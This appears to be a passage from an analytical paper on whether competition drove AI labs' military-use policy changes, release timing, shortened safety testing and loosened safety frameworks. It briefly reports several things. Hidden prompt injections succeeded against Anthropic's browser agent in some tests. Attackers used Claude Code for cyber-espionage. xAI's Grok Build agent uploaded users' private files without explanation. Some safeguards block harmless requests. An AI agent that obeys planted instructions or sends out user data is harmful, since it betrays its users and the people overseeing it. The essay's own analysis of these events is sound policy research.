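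Srnicek also distinguishes infrastructure suppliers such as Nvidia and Amazon, which want open foreign markets, from start-ups like OpenAI, which gain from a nationalist policy that keeps the technology from China. If so, the start-ups should have been keener on defense work, and OpenAI and Anthropic did change their rules before Meta and Google. But Google also had to reverse a well-known public promise, which may explain why it moved later. Amazon, which Srnicek groups with the suppliers, was a partner in Anthropic's defense deal, so the split over trade doesn't seem to extend to military sales.

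The reasons the companies gave mostly fit the geopolitical part of his account. Clegg wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones and become the world's standard. Anduril and OpenAI wrote of an accelerating race between the United States and China. OpenAI (2024) published its approach to national security on October 24, 2024, the day the White House released a memorandum on the same subject. OpenAI argued that democracies should lead in AI, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Google's executives used almost the same sentence fifteen weeks later, with "equality" in place of "fairness".

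None of these statements gives a rival American lab as a reason. This is weak evidence that rivalry played no part, because staying ahead of China sounds better as a public reason than catching up with a competitor. The date of OpenAI's post is better evidence of motive, since the company had a position ready for the day of a government announcement and wrote that the White House's framework opened the way to more national security work.

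Meta also had a geopolitical reason to allow military use. Startup Daily reported that Meta's announcement came three days after Reuters revealed that China had reworked Llama for military purposes. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta's ban was restraining American contractors without stopping Chinese ones. According to Fortune (2024), Clegg was mainly trying to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Since Llama is free, Meta can't have expected much direct revenue from letting the Pentagon use it, so geopolitics explains its decision better than the cost of models does.

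### How much the contracts were worth

The awards of July 2025 were small for companies of this size. Anthropic described its own as a two-year agreement with a $200 million ceiling, or at most $100 million a year on average. OpenAI and Anthropic were each selling at a rate of several billion dollars a year by then, so $100 million would be between 1% and 10% of annual revenue for either company. For Google's parent, Alphabet, which took in about $350 billion in 2024, it would be about 0.03%.

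Earlier contracts were smaller still. Lazzaro wrote that in October 2024 the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each, and that none named OpenAI as the contractor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* counts more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon earmarked for nine AI companies in one fiscal year. But some of those companies were chosen because they own large stakes in the labs, so the total is a poor measure of the labs' own income.

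If the labs made these decisions for money, they probably expected to earn it later. Erica Brescia, an investor at Redpoint Ventures, told Hays that defense contracts can last for years and make a company's position easier to defend. A former Pentagon official said of contractors, "Once you get in, you want to expand." One AI executive thought large-scale military use could make the products more useful sooner.

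The labs' backers may have had more to gain than the labs did. Microsoft had spent years preparing its cloud so that defense agencies could use OpenAI's models. Amazon, Anthropic's largest backer at the time, was perhaps the Pentagon's biggest cloud provider, with government contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and Claude could make that business more attractive. Microsoft and Amazon are the superstakeholders in the Harvard Law Review's account, but there is no public evidence that either company pressed its lab to change its rules.

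### Signs of reaction to rivals

| Date | Move | Time since previous move | Outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI drops "military and warfare" | – | Work with DARPA under way |
| June 6, 2024 | Anthropic allows government exceptions | 21 weeks | Amazon offers Claude to intelligence agencies |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta opens Llama to defense users | 22 weeks | White House memorandum 11 days before; Reuters report 3 days before |
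| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon | 3 days | Presidential election 2 days before |
| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril | 4 weeks | Change of president approaching |
| February 4, 2025 | Google drops its pledges | 9 weeks | New president in office for 15 days |
| July 14, 2025 | Pentagon awards to four labs | 23 weeks | Presidential orders to speed up military buying |

Three of the seven moves fall within a month of each other, but the first almost certainly didn't prompt the second. The second was a three-way partnership on a classified system, announced three days after the first move, which is too little time to negotiate such a deal. Claude had also become available on Palantir's platform earlier that month. OpenAI's deal with Anduril came four weeks after Anthropic's with Palantir, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* cited both as evidence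 that such partnerships were spreading. Four weeks is long enough to speed up an announcement but probably too short to start and finish the negotiations.

The same contractors also appear in several of the deals. Palantir worked with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in August, then with Llama and Claude in November. Anduril partnered with Meta in November and with OpenAI in December. Contractors who want several models to choose from would sign similar deals with several labs even if the labs ignored each other. Their deals could also lead labs to compete, because once Palantir was selling OpenAI's models to intelligence agencies and the military, Anthropic had a reason to want Claude sold there too. Those two deals were thirteen weeks apart, which is enough time for Anthropic to have reacted this way, but no public document shows that it did.

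The most direct evidence of rivalry comes from an unnamed AI executive, who called the rush to get models into the military "a massive land grab", the phrase in Hays's title. The phrase implies a fear that rivals would get there first, and the Pentagon's rules make that fear reasonable. Security clearance for a computer system is slow and expensive, and Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies that had already mastered government contracting had a head start. A lab that waited until its rivals were established might have struggled to catch up.

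Competition may therefore have made the labs move sooner than they otherwise would have. But Simmons and colleagues' test for competition requires a lab that changed its rules because of another, and the executive didn't identify one. There is also no public account of a lab losing a defense customer to a close rival and then relaxing its policy.

Looser imitation probably played a part. An investor told Hays that attitudes began to shift with "American Dynamism", an essay published around 2022 by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Executives then started to think that working with the military was good, the investor said. People also moved between the companies. In October 2024, OpenAI hired its new head of information security from Palantir. A group of technology executives with ties to Meta, OpenAI and Palantir later became Army officers.

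AI companies may also have partly created the government demand they were all responding to, if lobbying helped increase Pentagon spending. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that the nine companies it studied raised their defense lobbying spending from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees also gave about 60% more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.

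### Whether American politics is enough

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Google's decision came just weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Trump's return to office may explain Google's timing, but demand for AI grew under both him and Joe Biden. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules while Biden was president, and Meta announced its exception the day before the 2024 election.

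There is little evidence from labs outside the United States. Hays reported that Pentagon agencies were testing models from Mistral, a French company, along with those from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows American demand for Mistral's models but reveals little about Mistral's own attitude, because people can download and test many of its models without asking the company. A better test would be whether Mistral relaxed its rules for European armies at about the same time.

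China offers a rougher comparison. The reports about Llama show that military interest in language models wasn't confined to the United States. But Chinese companies had drawn closer to their government earlier, because it coerced them. Public Seminar recounts that Beijing began to tighten control over its technology giants in late 2020, more than three years before OpenAI edited its policy, with antitrust fines and by stopping Ant Group's $34 billion share sale. The comparison suggests that rivalry between the two countries can explain why both governments wanted help from their technology companies, but that decisions in Washington better explain why the American labs acted when they did.

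### Employees and boards

Employees objected again in the summer of 2024, with less success. Staff at Google DeepMind signed a letter protesting the company's work for military organizations. According to Hays, Google had reportedly promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 never to use the start-up's technology for military purposes. Within months of the letter, Google removed its weapons pledge.

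Hays attributes some of the change since 2018 to the layoffs that followed the pandemic, which made protest riskier. The layoffs would be another cause shared by the labs. Many senior people left OpenAI during 2024, but Lazzaro saw no way to tell whether the company's military plans played any part.

The bodies that were supposed to protect the labs' missions rarely appear in this record. OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that its product policy and national security teams reviewed each proposed military use, but it didn't mention the nonprofit's board. Anthropic left government exceptions to its own judgment, and neither its June post nor its announcement with Palantir mentions the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors or trustees may have discussed these decisions in private, but there is no public sign that any of them tried to block or delay a decision or attach conditions to it.

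OpenAI presented its national security work as part of its mission of benefiting humanity, and Anthropic argued that Claude could help elected governments promote peace. A director who accepted those arguments would have had no reason to resist the work, even without competitors. This makes it harder to argue for competitive override, which requires a restraint that would have held without pressure from rivals.

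## The record on reasoning models and agents

Rivalry should be easier to see in the labs' products, which customers can compare, than in their defense deals. From September 2024 the labs released reasoning models, agents that operate a computer and agents that write code, and the quicker followers were only a few months behind the leader. But the order of release doesn't match the labs' legal forms, and the labs release so much that many launches would have fallen close together even if no lab was reacting to another. Prices, launch hours and the time allowed for safety tests are better evidence that the labs react to each other.

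In the three tables below, a "closed test" is open only to people the lab picks. A "preview" is open to the public or to subscribers but has a label such as "beta" or "experimental". A "general" release has no such label.

### Reasoning models

A lab trains a reasoning model by giving a language model problems with checkable answers and rewarding reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

| Lab | Model | Date | Stage | Days after o1-preview |
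|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | Preview | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | Preview | 69 |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 5, 2024 | General | 84 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | Preview | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 20, 2025 | General | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | Preview | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | General | 165 |
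| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | General | 278 |

The programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that by the time Anthropic released a reasoning model, Meta and Mistral had the only big model families without one.

The quickest to follow OpenAI was DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek had no prospect of a Pentagon contract, so American defense demand can't explain its timing. Sixty-nine days is very little time to start from nothing, but DeepSeek had already described the training method it later used for R1 in a February 2024 paper, seven months before o1-preview. This suggests that several labs were developing the technique at the same time. OpenAI still taught its rivals something by showing that the approach worked, and DeepSeek taught them more by publishing R1's weights and an account of its training.

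It is harder to tell whether Anthropic was reacting to competitors. The training data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ends in October 2024, as Willison notes, so R1 can't have been the reason for building the underlying model. But o1-preview was already public by then, and labs add reasoning at a later stage of training. Anthropic had five months to respond to OpenAI, and the dates don't show whether it would have added reasoning without OpenAI's example.

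The order of release also depends on whether previews count. Google was the first American company to follow OpenAI if they do. Counting only general releases, Anthropic came 81 days after o1 and Google 194. Most of the gap between Anthropic and Google comes from Google's broad use of the label "experimental", since people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's app since March.

### Agents that operate a computer

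A computer-use agent looks at a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke, then looks at the new screen and repeats. Anthropic released this ability in public beta in October 2024.

| Lab | Product | Date | Stage | Days after Anthropic's beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Computer use in Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 22, 2024 | Preview | 0 |
| Google | Project Mariner | December 11, 2024 | Closed test | 50 |
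| OpenAI | Operator | January 23, 2025 | Preview | 93 |
| Google | Project Mariner | May 20, 2025 | Preview | 210 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | General, for paying users | 268 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | August 26, 2025 | Closed test | 308 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | October 7, 2025 | Preview | 350 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | October 21, 2025 | Browser released for Macs, its agent mode in preview | 364 |

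*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025, none of which came from xAI or Meta.

Anthropic's two rows differ. It released a tool for developers before any rival lab had set an example. Ten months later it was more hesitant about an agent that works in an ordinary person's browser, letting in 1,000 subscribers 40 days after OpenAI had offered ChatGPT agent to paying users in general. Anthropic said that in its own tests, malicious instructions hidden in things like web pages and emails had succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defenses and 11.2% of the time with them. This is a small example of a lab holding back while a rival sold a similar product, though a company with less computing power to spare might have started small anyway.

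### Coding agents

| Lab | Product | Date | Stage | Days after Claude Code's preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Jules | December 11, 2024 | Closed test | 75 before |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | February 24, 2025 | Preview | 0 |
| OpenAI | Codex CLI | April 16, 2025 | Preview | 51 |
| OpenAI | Codex (cloud version) | May 16, 2025 | Preview | 81 |
| Google | Jules | May 20, 2025 | Preview | 85 |
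| Anthropic | Claude Code | May 22, 2025 | General | 87 |
| Google | Gemini CLI | June 25, 2025 | Preview | 121 |
| Google | Jules | August 6, 2025 | General | 163 |
| OpenAI | Codex | October 6, 2025 | General | 224 |
| xAI | Grok Build | May 14, 2026 | Preview | 444 |

In May 2025 three labs announced coding agents within six days. Google made its announcement at its annual developer conference and Anthropic at a developer conference of its own. Both companies had set the dates well in advance, so the timing is weak evidence of a scramble. None of the labs opened this market, since the start-up Cognition had announced a coding agent, Devin, in March 2024.

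xAI's first preview came 359 days after Google's, the slowest of the other three. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) describes Grok Build as an attempt to catch up in a lucrative market. At first only people paying $300 a month could use it, according to Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build*. For this one product the competitive explanation fits well: a laggard, a named rival and customers who were going elsewhere.

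### Whether the lag follows legal form

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with unusual structures, were the quickest on average. Counting from the first preview in each table, OpenAI was on average 48 days behind the leader, Anthropic 55 and Google 131. If a nonprofit parent or a trust slowed a lab's products down, we would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to trail.

That ranking changes if closed tests also count. Google then leads in coding agents, and the averages become 49 days for Google, 73 for OpenAI and 80 for Anthropic. Neither ranking includes xAI or Meta, which had no agent in the survey by the end of 2025. The ordinary companies therefore range from one of the fastest labs to the slowest, a wider spread than any gap between them and OpenAI or Anthropic. Money, staff and what each company chose to work on must explain most of that spread.

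Anthropic's Trust lacked a board majority for nearly all of this period, so the tables can't show what effect a strong structure would have. They do show that OpenAI and Anthropic went first when no other lab was ahead of them, which counts somewhat against the idea that competition overrides legal structure.

An earlier case fits the claim better. Anthropic has written that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Anthropic released Claude 104 days later. Competitive override predicts that a lab will hold back until a rival releases a product, then release its own. But the Trust didn't exist yet, so if competition overrode anything, it was the founders' own policy. Anthropic was also a young company in 2022 and may not have been ready to sell anything.

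### How much closeness to expect by chance

Suppose each of a lab's four rivals makes 12 notable releases a year, and the dates fall at random. The rivals make 48 releases between them, so the number to expect within seven days either side of any given date is

48 × 14 ÷ 365 = 1.84.

The chance of at least one rival launch within a week of a given launch is 1 − e^−1.84, or 84%, so we learn almost nothing from finding one.

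The answer depends on how much counts as notable.

| Releases a year by each of four rivals | Chance of one within seven days | Chance of one on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 3% |
| 6 | 60% | 6% |
| 12 | 84% | 12% |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, offers a rough check. It had tracked 71 models by September 2024 (*o1-preview*) and 155 by February 2026 (*Claude Opus 4.6*). That is about 60 new models a year from all developers, so 48 from four labs is too many if only models count. The figure is more plausible if it includes products such as Codex and Jules.

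By late 2026 it may have been too few. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, according to *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026), an issue of FORSMILE's weekly digest in Japanese, which also lists two OpenAI models for that week. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. For the same week, FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026) lists Carbon's general release and Google's cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released on November 17, and two Google models from that week, Gemini 4 Neon and the world-simulating Genie 4. If Astra and Sol count as one launch, two of Anthropic's rivals made eight launches in the three weeks those issues cover. At that pace, any 14-day stretch would contain about five, and Anthropic could hardly have found a week without one.

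The formula treats release dates as random, but labs avoid weekends and Christmas and save announcements for conferences. These habits produce more coincidences than random dates would, even if no lab reacts to another. A proper test would list every release over several years, shuffle each lab's dates among the working days of the same season, and count how often a shuffled calendar is as crowded as the real one. Only crowding beyond what the shuffled calendars show would need explaining, and shared causes such as a new generation of chips would explain some of it.

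### Launches timed against a rival

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other on February 5, 2026 (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). Chance is a poor explanation. If five labs each launched four major models a year, on random working days and at random times within the same two-hour window, two labs would launch within 15 minutes of each other about once in seven years. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI had timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's, in a week when the companies were also about to run competing Super Bowl advertisements.

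OpenAI probably changed only the hour or day of the launch, though. It attributed the improvements in Codex to research projects lasting months or years. A company that times a launch to upstage a rival is reacting to that rival, but it can do so without cutting anything. OpenAI had done something similar in May 2024, when it presented GPT-4o the day before Google's conference.

Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) pointed out a one-week gap between an Anthropic model and GPT-5.5 that April. By comparison, that gap is weak evidence, because the 84% figure applies to gaps of this kind.

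Chief executives sometimes say publicly that they are reacting to a rival. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, which matched the estimate of about two weeks that Altman had given on January 17, before R1 came out. If R1 affected that launch at all, it may have affected the price, since Altman said on January 23 that free users would get the model too.

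The end of 2025 gives a stronger case. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI to concentrate staff on improving ChatGPT, and the company released GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI could not have built the model in ten days, and it said the work had begun months before, but it could have delayed other projects in that time to release a nearly finished model sooner.

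Prices can change faster than either. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of a word. In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In November it priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Eight days later OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. FORSMILE reports that these were 20% below the previous Astra's prices, which must have been $10 and $50.

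Cheaper chips could have let both labs cut their prices that autumn, but wouldn't by themselves lead two companies to choose the same pair of prices twice. A preference for round numbers might be part of the explanation. OpenAI also claimed in its announcement that Astra beat Fable 5.2, which its rival had released only eight days before, by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. This is about as clear as public evidence of a reaction to a rival can be. The reaction is also harmless, since nobody designed the nonprofit or the Trust to keep prices up.

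### Less time for safety tests

A shortened safety test would matter much more. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for such tests from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeated this, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called the change "reckless". City AM attributes it to OpenAI's race to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

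All these accounts go back to a single newspaper report, so they count as one source. That report seems fairly reliable on the facts because it drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The timing also fits, since OpenAI released both its reasoning model o3 and the first version of Codex five days later.

It is less certain why testing periods became shorter. GPT-4's six months is a generous baseline, because OpenAI was then releasing a major model perhaps once a year. A lab that launches a product every month and tests each one for six months would have six in testing at any time. Smaller, more frequent updates would shorten testing somewhat even if OpenAI had no competitors, and automated tests also save time. But a lab chooses how often to release, and competition is an obvious reason to release often.

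A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI throughout, but its control was evidently not enough to keep the longer tests. OpenAI may still have tested for longer than it would have under ordinary shareholders, but checking this would require similar figures from Google, Meta and xAI.

Hurry can also affect the product rather than the testing schedule. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it had set the model's safeguards conservatively to release it "both safely and quickly". The safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and they sometimes block harmless requests. Customers therefore bore part of the burden of a fast release, because they got a more cautious product. This is different from cutting tests, at least if the safeguards work.

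### The safeguards that came with the agents

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 kinds of information about each of their 30 agents, using public documents and letters from developers. Eight of the 45 concern safety and evaluation, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. They found no information for 135 of those entries. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had also found plenty of information on what agents can do and very little on their risks.

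The frontier labs do better than the rest on safety disclosure. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports as its headline finding that only four products have an "agent-specific system card". This is a published account of the tests and risks of the agent itself, not just the model inside it. All four products come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

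| Agent | Safety document | Some of its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Its own system card | Works on a virtual computer; asks before a purchase; signs its web requests so that sites can identify it |
| Codex (OpenAI) | System card | Users choose, for each project, which websites it may reach |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A section of the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5 | Reads but doesn't edit by default; asks before changing files or running commands |
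| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | Its own system card | A separate check on each action before it runs |

The count of four is slightly too high. Staufer and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card, and their detailed entry for Claude Code cites the model's card. However, Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents for which they found information under all eight safety headings. Good documentation doesn't make an agent safe, and Claude Code's entry also records that attackers used it in a cyber-espionage campaign.

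None of this evidence separates the labs by legal form. Staufer and colleagues name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft as the most thorough reporters, and two of those are ordinary listed companies. Being a large developer with its own frontier models predicts disclosure better than having a trust does. The AI Agent Index places 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of nine of them disclose no safety tests of the agent itself. Five of the 30 agents in the index are Chinese, and only one of those has a published safety framework, though Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese developers may have frameworks they don't publish.

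By 2026 the labs were also becoming alike in releasing models more cautiously. In June Anthropic released one model in two versions: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed and went to a small group defending computer systems. In October Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber defenders before anyone else, and OpenAI limited its biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind, to approved organizations, as FORSMILE reports. Google's restriction lasted less than three weeks, while Anthropic was still vetting organizations that wanted Mythos in November. Much of this probably has a shared cause, since the models had become good enough at hacking to worry both the labs and the American government. The government worked with Anthropic on the Mythos release and tested Carbon before launch.

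The survey closed too early to cover xAI's Grok Build. Willison (2026) recounts in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that in July 2026, two months after the agent's launch, users discovered that running it in a folder could upload everything in that folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user had started it in a home directory and watched it send a password database, documents, photos and videos. Musk promised to delete the data, and xAI switched the feature off and published the agent's code. Claude Code, by contrast, asks permission before it reads files outside the folder where it started. xAI had not explained why its agent was uploading the files, so the incident doesn't show whether haste was the cause, though a latecomer in a hurry might well skip that sort of protection.

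## The record on safety commitments, loosened and tightened

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that their own safety requirements can depend on what their rivals do. These statements are probably the most direct public evidence of competitive pressure on safety decisions. But both labs, and a few others, also became more careful in some ways during 2025 and 2026, which suggests that competitive pressure doesn't always determine what labs do.

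### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models on a four-step scale and allowed a release only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm easier, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

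OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. Mowshowitz rejected that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the framework's first version had a Critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

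The new version also has a competitor clause, which makes a lab's own duties depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

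The full clause is narrower than that line suggests. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this. It could then lower its safeguards only if the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, if it announced the change publicly, and if its safeguards stayed more protective than the rival's.

Two of those conditions get easier to meet as rivals behave worse. Once one lab sells a model that helps people build a weapon, a second such model adds less to the overall risk. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but a careless rival sets a low minimum. If the rival's filters stopped 20 of every 100 dangerous requests, OpenAI could let its own rate drop from 95 to 21 and still meet that condition. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause so far.

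Besides citing rivalry, OpenAI said it revised its framework because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and it needed automated tests that could keep up. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after the reports that OpenAI had cut its testing time.

### Anthropic's earlier duty to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally relied on increasingly strict sets of safeguards called "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, was for models that could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. If a model was about to cross a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause. It called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

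The commitment always had exceptions. Williams and Freund found one in the first version for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor who was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, widened it. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, though it would also urge the American government to regulate. So Anthropic, the lab with a trust, had a broad competitor clause six months before OpenAI did.

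The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also said that if Anthropic needed ASL-3 safeguards and couldn't put them in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

Anthropic loosened smaller rules too, without mentioning rivals. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) explains that it finished a round of tests three days late in 2024 and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it decided that ASL-3 security needn't protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

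Anthropic said it made the last change because the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from a few thieves. That's reasonable, but the timing suggests that the difficulty of meeting the standard may also have mattered. A lab can have reasons to loosen its own rules even without pressure from competitors.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections among its own plans. It moved stronger measures, including security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model, to the industry recommendations, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

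Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public but not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic also dropped a duty to show, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

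Anthropic's stated reason is close to competitive override. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it changed the policy in anticipation rather than in response to a particular rival's move.

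Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the change. It said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also said that the US government had come to favor competitiveness and growth over safety rules, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report from the research organization RAND, which judged that the highest level of security for AI models was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

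These three problems are separate from competition. The tests would be just as ambiguous, and the security just as hard to build, if Anthropic had no competitors. Competition matters when Anthropic considers how to respond to the problems. Under the old policy, a lab that couldn't build a required safeguard would have to stop, and it would lose much more by stopping if other labs carried on. Competition therefore seems to have been a necessary part of Anthropic's reasoning, but not all of it.

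### Duties that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic would still delay its work. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first two rows of the table come from the appendix, and the last row follows from what they leave out.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
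| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protections, and delay if necessary |
| A close rival has weak protections, or Anthropic can't tell | No duty to delay |

The commitment doesn't cover the case people worry about most, a close race against a careless rival. Even when every rival seems careful, it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that they are, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information. Anthropic also promised to make a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at a similar or lower cost, though it wouldn't necessarily delay anything to do so.

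Anthropic's structure does have a role here. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. The trustees therefore have a say when Anthropic would be setting aside its caution because of competition. The safeguard is modest, because there is no public example of the trustees refusing and the board only has to consult them before rewriting the policy, but it gives the Trust a larger role than it had in the military decisions of 2024.

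On April 29, 2026, version 3.2 gave the trustees additional powers. They can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and they have a right to regular briefings. The change came fifteen days after the Trust's appointees first became a majority of the board. Anthropic hasn't linked the two events, but the timing is what one would expect if the Trust's majority made a difference.

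### The policy from April to November 2026

Version 3.1, from April, added that Anthropic might pause even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. Anthropic must now give completely unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with ordinary clearance, as before. It must also say publicly, in general terms, when it has redacted a report.

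Anthropic had the most trouble defining when AI was dramatically speeding up AI research. It rewrote that threshold in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the fastest extended pace before AI contributed much to research and the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. The threshold isn't met if AI is merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

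Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. METR had seen the private version of the report, where the figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed.

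On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The announcement may support an argument for version 3.0 that Williams and Freund report. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold met, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Declaring one had smaller consequences under the new policy, and Anthropic did so before the evidence from its existing models required it. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and securities law punishes companies that hide risks from investors, so the new policy may not explain the early declaration.

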